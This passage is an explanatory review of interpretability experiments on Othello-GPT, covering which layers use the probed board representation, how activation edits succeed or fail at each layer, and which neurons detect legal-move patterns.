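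Editing every layer can push the residual stream much further than any real board would, because probe directions from different layers are similar and the eight additions largely accumulate. *MetaOthello* also edited every layer and warns that this may intervene too strongly. Baldwin's examples show that an edit after a single block can be enough, but they are individual cases rather than a benchmark result.

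## At which layers does the model use the board, and when does it do without it?

Othello-GPT turns the board into predicted moves mainly in blocks 5 to 7. Edits to the whole board work best after blocks 4 and 5, slightly before the layer where probes read the board most accurately. In one set of experiments, edits after blocks 7 and 8 had no effect, probably because the network had already scored the moves. In the second half of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right, but edits to the board still change its predictions.

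### Swapping in the board from another move

When researchers edit several layers in a row, they can't tell from a correct prediction which edits mattered. Hazineh and colleagues therefore edited one layer at a time. They took an unfinished game and two possible next moves, ran the network on the game with one move added, and changed the activations so that the probe decoded the board the other move would have produced.

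Suppose Black has opened with C5, and White can reply with C4, which captures D4, or C6, which captures D5. The two resulting boards differ on four squares (C4, C6, D4 and D5), and Black's legal moves are almost entirely different:

| White's reply | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| C4 | B3, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |

If the network receives C5 and C6 but the edit swaps in the board after C4, the predictions should change from the second list to the first.

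To make such an edit, the researchers needed an activation vector that the probe would decode to the target board. Many vectors do, because the probe converts 512 numbers into 192, three for each square. The researchers used gradient descent to find one, according to their earlier report, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks* (Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang). They then replaced the original vector with it at the latest move, in one layer only, and let the network finish its computation.

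Hazineh and colleagues compared the resulting move scores with those the network produces when it actually receives the other move. They averaged the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores over 50 games and subtracted the similarity without an edit. The edits raised the similarity most in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though probes are close to their highest accuracy there.

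Chiu and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they flipped single discs in the model's board representation and recorded how the score of one chosen move changed. Probes were about equally accurate after blocks 5 to 8, but the flips worked noticeably better at some layers than at others. After block 6, flips that should make a move legal generally raised its score, and flips that should make it illegal lowered it, so some later block must still use the board.

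Cosine similarity is a coarse measure here. Adding the same number to every score changes the similarity but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Most moves are illegal on both boards, which can make the scores look alike even when the legal moves differ. The test shows where edits have the most effect, but not how often they produce the right set of moves.

### Replacing the whole stream

Baldwin tested single layers on a larger scale, with a more drastic edit. He chose a log-probability for each state of each square and multiplied these by the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. The resulting vector represents only the new board. He replaced the entire residual stream after one block with this vector, which also erased anything the probe doesn't read.

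Baldwin made about 28,000 of these replacements, using boards from different games, and measured how much probability the network gave to illegal moves. Replacements after blocks 4 and 5 worked best, although his probes were most accurate after block 6. In one example, he replaced the board of a ten-move game after block 4. The probabilities were uneven, but the network still clearly separated the legal moves from the illegal ones.

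When Baldwin made the replacement too early, the decoded board mostly reverted to the true one. When he made it too late, the new activations lacked information that the network needs to calculate legal moves.

Late edits seem to fail for different reasons in the two experiments. Baldwin's replacement deletes any move scores that earlier blocks have written, and too few blocks remain to calculate new ones. Hazineh and colleagues' edit seems to leave the old scores in place, since deleting them should have made the predictions worse, and the predictions didn't change. Both results make sense if the network has mostly worked out which moves are legal by the end of block 7.

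Baldwin also edited the network's information about whose turn it is, which a linear probe can read with over 99% accuracy. In one game he added the "Black to play" direction after block 1, although White was to move. The decoded board didn't change immediately, but the next few blocks rebuilt it to fit the new player. The network then predicted two wrong moves along with the right ones. In another game, the network recovered a fairly coherent board even when Baldwin made the change after block 3. Edits at later blocks had to be stronger, which fits the idea that the early blocks are still computing who owns each disc.

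### Why edits after the last block fail

After block 8, the model only rescales the residual stream and applies the unembedding. The unembedding adds up evidence for each move, but it can't jointly check the three conditions for a legal move: an empty square, an opposing disc next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the end of the line.

A network could therefore use the board for every prediction and still fail Hazineh and colleagues' test after block 8. It would pass only if the probe directions happened to line up with the unembedding in a way that gave the right scores.

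The same problem affects their conclusion that one-block models don't use the board representation, which they based on edits having little effect on predictions. The only block might collect information about the board with its attention heads and use it in its MLP before the edit takes place. Editing between those two steps would be a fairer test. A four-block model with one attention head per block gave results similar to those of the full-size model, so a network doesn't need eight blocks to use its board representation.

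The lack of an effect after block 7 is more informative, because block 8's eight attention heads and 2,048 neurons could still use the edited board. It suggests that block 8 does little to work out which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues' measurements support this. When they applied the unembedding early, the top prediction was illegal 1.5% of the time after block 6 and 0.4% after block 7.

### How the network reads legal moves from the board

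The neuron that led Nanda to the mine/yours labels shows how the network can combine the three conditions. Called L5N1393 in his numbering, it responds when C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the player's own, which makes C0 a legal move. (Nanda numbers columns from 0, so these squares are C1, D2 and E3 in Li and colleagues' notation.)

Nanda found the neuron by comparing two 30-move sequences that differed only in the last move, with C0 legal after one and illegal after the other. Copying this neuron's activation from the first run into the second recovered 75% of the difference in C0's score. When he compared the neuron's input weights with the probe directions, they also matched the three conditions.

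This description of the neuron is incomplete. Almost all of its strongest activations occurred when the pattern was present, but the pattern was sometimes present when the activation was negative. The neuron also slightly raised the score for D1, which makes no sense because D1 is occupied when the pattern is present.

jylin04 searched for such neurons systematically. There are 1,036 patterns of this kind in Othello, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs. In blocks 5 to 7, neurons that each promote a single move recognise 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. If neurons that serve several moves also count and the threshold is 0.9, the share is 90.6%. Blocks 1 to 3 have few neurons of this type.

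Switching off one of these pattern neurons in blocks 4 to 7 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. In block 8, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of their moves by an average of 15%, so these neurons suppress legal moves. jylin04 suggests that this helps the network give all legal moves equal probability, which training on random games rewards. A move that captures discs along several lines might otherwise get too high a probability, because several neurons would promote it.

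In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues looked for a wider range of rules by training a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In block 6, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network stayed accurate when they replaced well-explained neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons, especially in blocks 6 and 7.

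The researchers also tested whether these neurons affect the particular moves their rules describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the legal move's probability | Target pattern | Other pattern |
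|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 10% of its original value, all 60 squares | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Falls below 1%, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Falls below 10%, outside the central 4×4 squares | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 1%, outside the central 4×4 squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

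Removing the neurons clearly affects moves that fit their pattern more than other moves, but the model still predicts most of the moves that fit. In one example, the score of a legal move fell from 8.6 to 4.0, still well above the 2.2 for the illegal moves. The researchers conclude that the network must have other ways of predicting these moves, which their trees don't capture.

### Why the network can undo early edits

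If blocks 5 to 7 read the board, an edit after block 2 or 3 should also work, unless something reverses it first. Li and colleagues saw block 6 undo an edit made after block 5. They got the best results by editing after block 4 and after each of the four later blocks, although the last edit comes just before the unembedding and probably adds little.

The simplest explanation is that the network continues its normal calculation, and attention heads bring in information about the true board from earlier, unedited moves. Probe accuracy rises until block 6, so blocks 5 and 6 must still be adding information about who owns each disc, and an early edit has to outweigh everything they add.

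Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that later blocks may use information from earlier layers that remains in the residual stream. For example, pushing a disc towards "mine" doesn't delete the record of who placed it or which move captured it. The number of layers needed probably also depends on the strength of each edit, since Nanda and Baldwin each changed predictions with a single edit after adjusting its size.

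Another possibility is that the network stores backup copies of the board, because it was trained with dropout. Singh and colleagues tested this by removing the probe directions for each square after block 6 and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded there was no second copy.

That figure is suspiciously low, because always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time over full games. A properly trained probe should do better than the reported figure even if no information about the board remains. Perhaps the new probe didn't train properly, or the test set contained equal numbers of each state. Even if the result is correct, it only rules out a second linear copy in the same stream at the same depth. The network could still reconstruct the board from earlier moves.

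Nanda and colleagues also mention self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a change to an earlier part. Researchers have seen this in language models, where they call it the Hydra effect. Nanda noticed something similar in Othello-GPT, where the MLP in block 8 lowered a move's score less after he changed an earlier activation. He suspected that dropout was responsible. The pattern neurons in block 8 could also explain it. If they even out the scores of legal moves, they will partly cancel any change to one of those scores, whether or not the network has learned to repair damage.

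Of these explanations, the return of information about the true board has the most direct support, at least for early edits. It can't explain why edits made after block 8 fail, because no attention heads remain after that point.

### Legal moves before the full board

From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing two layers for each position: the earliest at which the probe gets all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the unembedding gives exactly the right set of legal moves. If the network always worked out the complete board before the legal moves, the board should never appear at the later layer.

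The network doesn't need all 64 squares to find the legal moves, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two looser criteria. One required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move possible. The legal moves still came before the board state in many late positions.

Late in the game, the network could also find legal moves in simpler ways. Few empty squares remain, and each is more likely to be legal than earlier in the game. If all of them are legal, the network only needs to identify the empty squares, which it can do after the first attention step. jylin04 also found neurons that respond to the move number rather than to particular moves. These could raise the scores of corners and edges, which are more often legal late in the game.

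Such shortcuts would sometimes produce errors, and the network's predictions do get worse as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the average probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58.

Even so, the network keeps using the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. This 94% reduction is almost as large as the one in their main test.

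The result conflicts with Hazineh and colleagues' suggestion that the network might rely only on surface statistics late in the game. They suggested this because their late-game edits had a weak effect. But they edited a single layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited several, and they often had to change many squares at once. The weak effect may therefore come from their method rather than from a change in how the network works.

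Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations for how the network can predict legal moves before it computes the board. It may have several circuits for predicting legal moves, only some of which use the board. Or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and use the board to correct it later. The second explanation fits the steady improvement in predictions from block to block, but both could be true, since a simple circuit could produce the early prediction.

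The late-game edits don't distinguish between these two explanations, because the reported average covers all positions after move 30, including those where the model computes the board before it predicts the moves. A better test would edit only positions where the model predicts the moves first. The edits should often fail there if a separate circuit produces the final predictions, but should work as well as elsewhere if the network uses the board to correct an early guess.

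A network that predicted moves from the board alone would also have to make the same predictions after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates this idea with a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal map is enough to determine its movements. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello-GPT trained on championship games does not meet this requirement, because it can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this problem.
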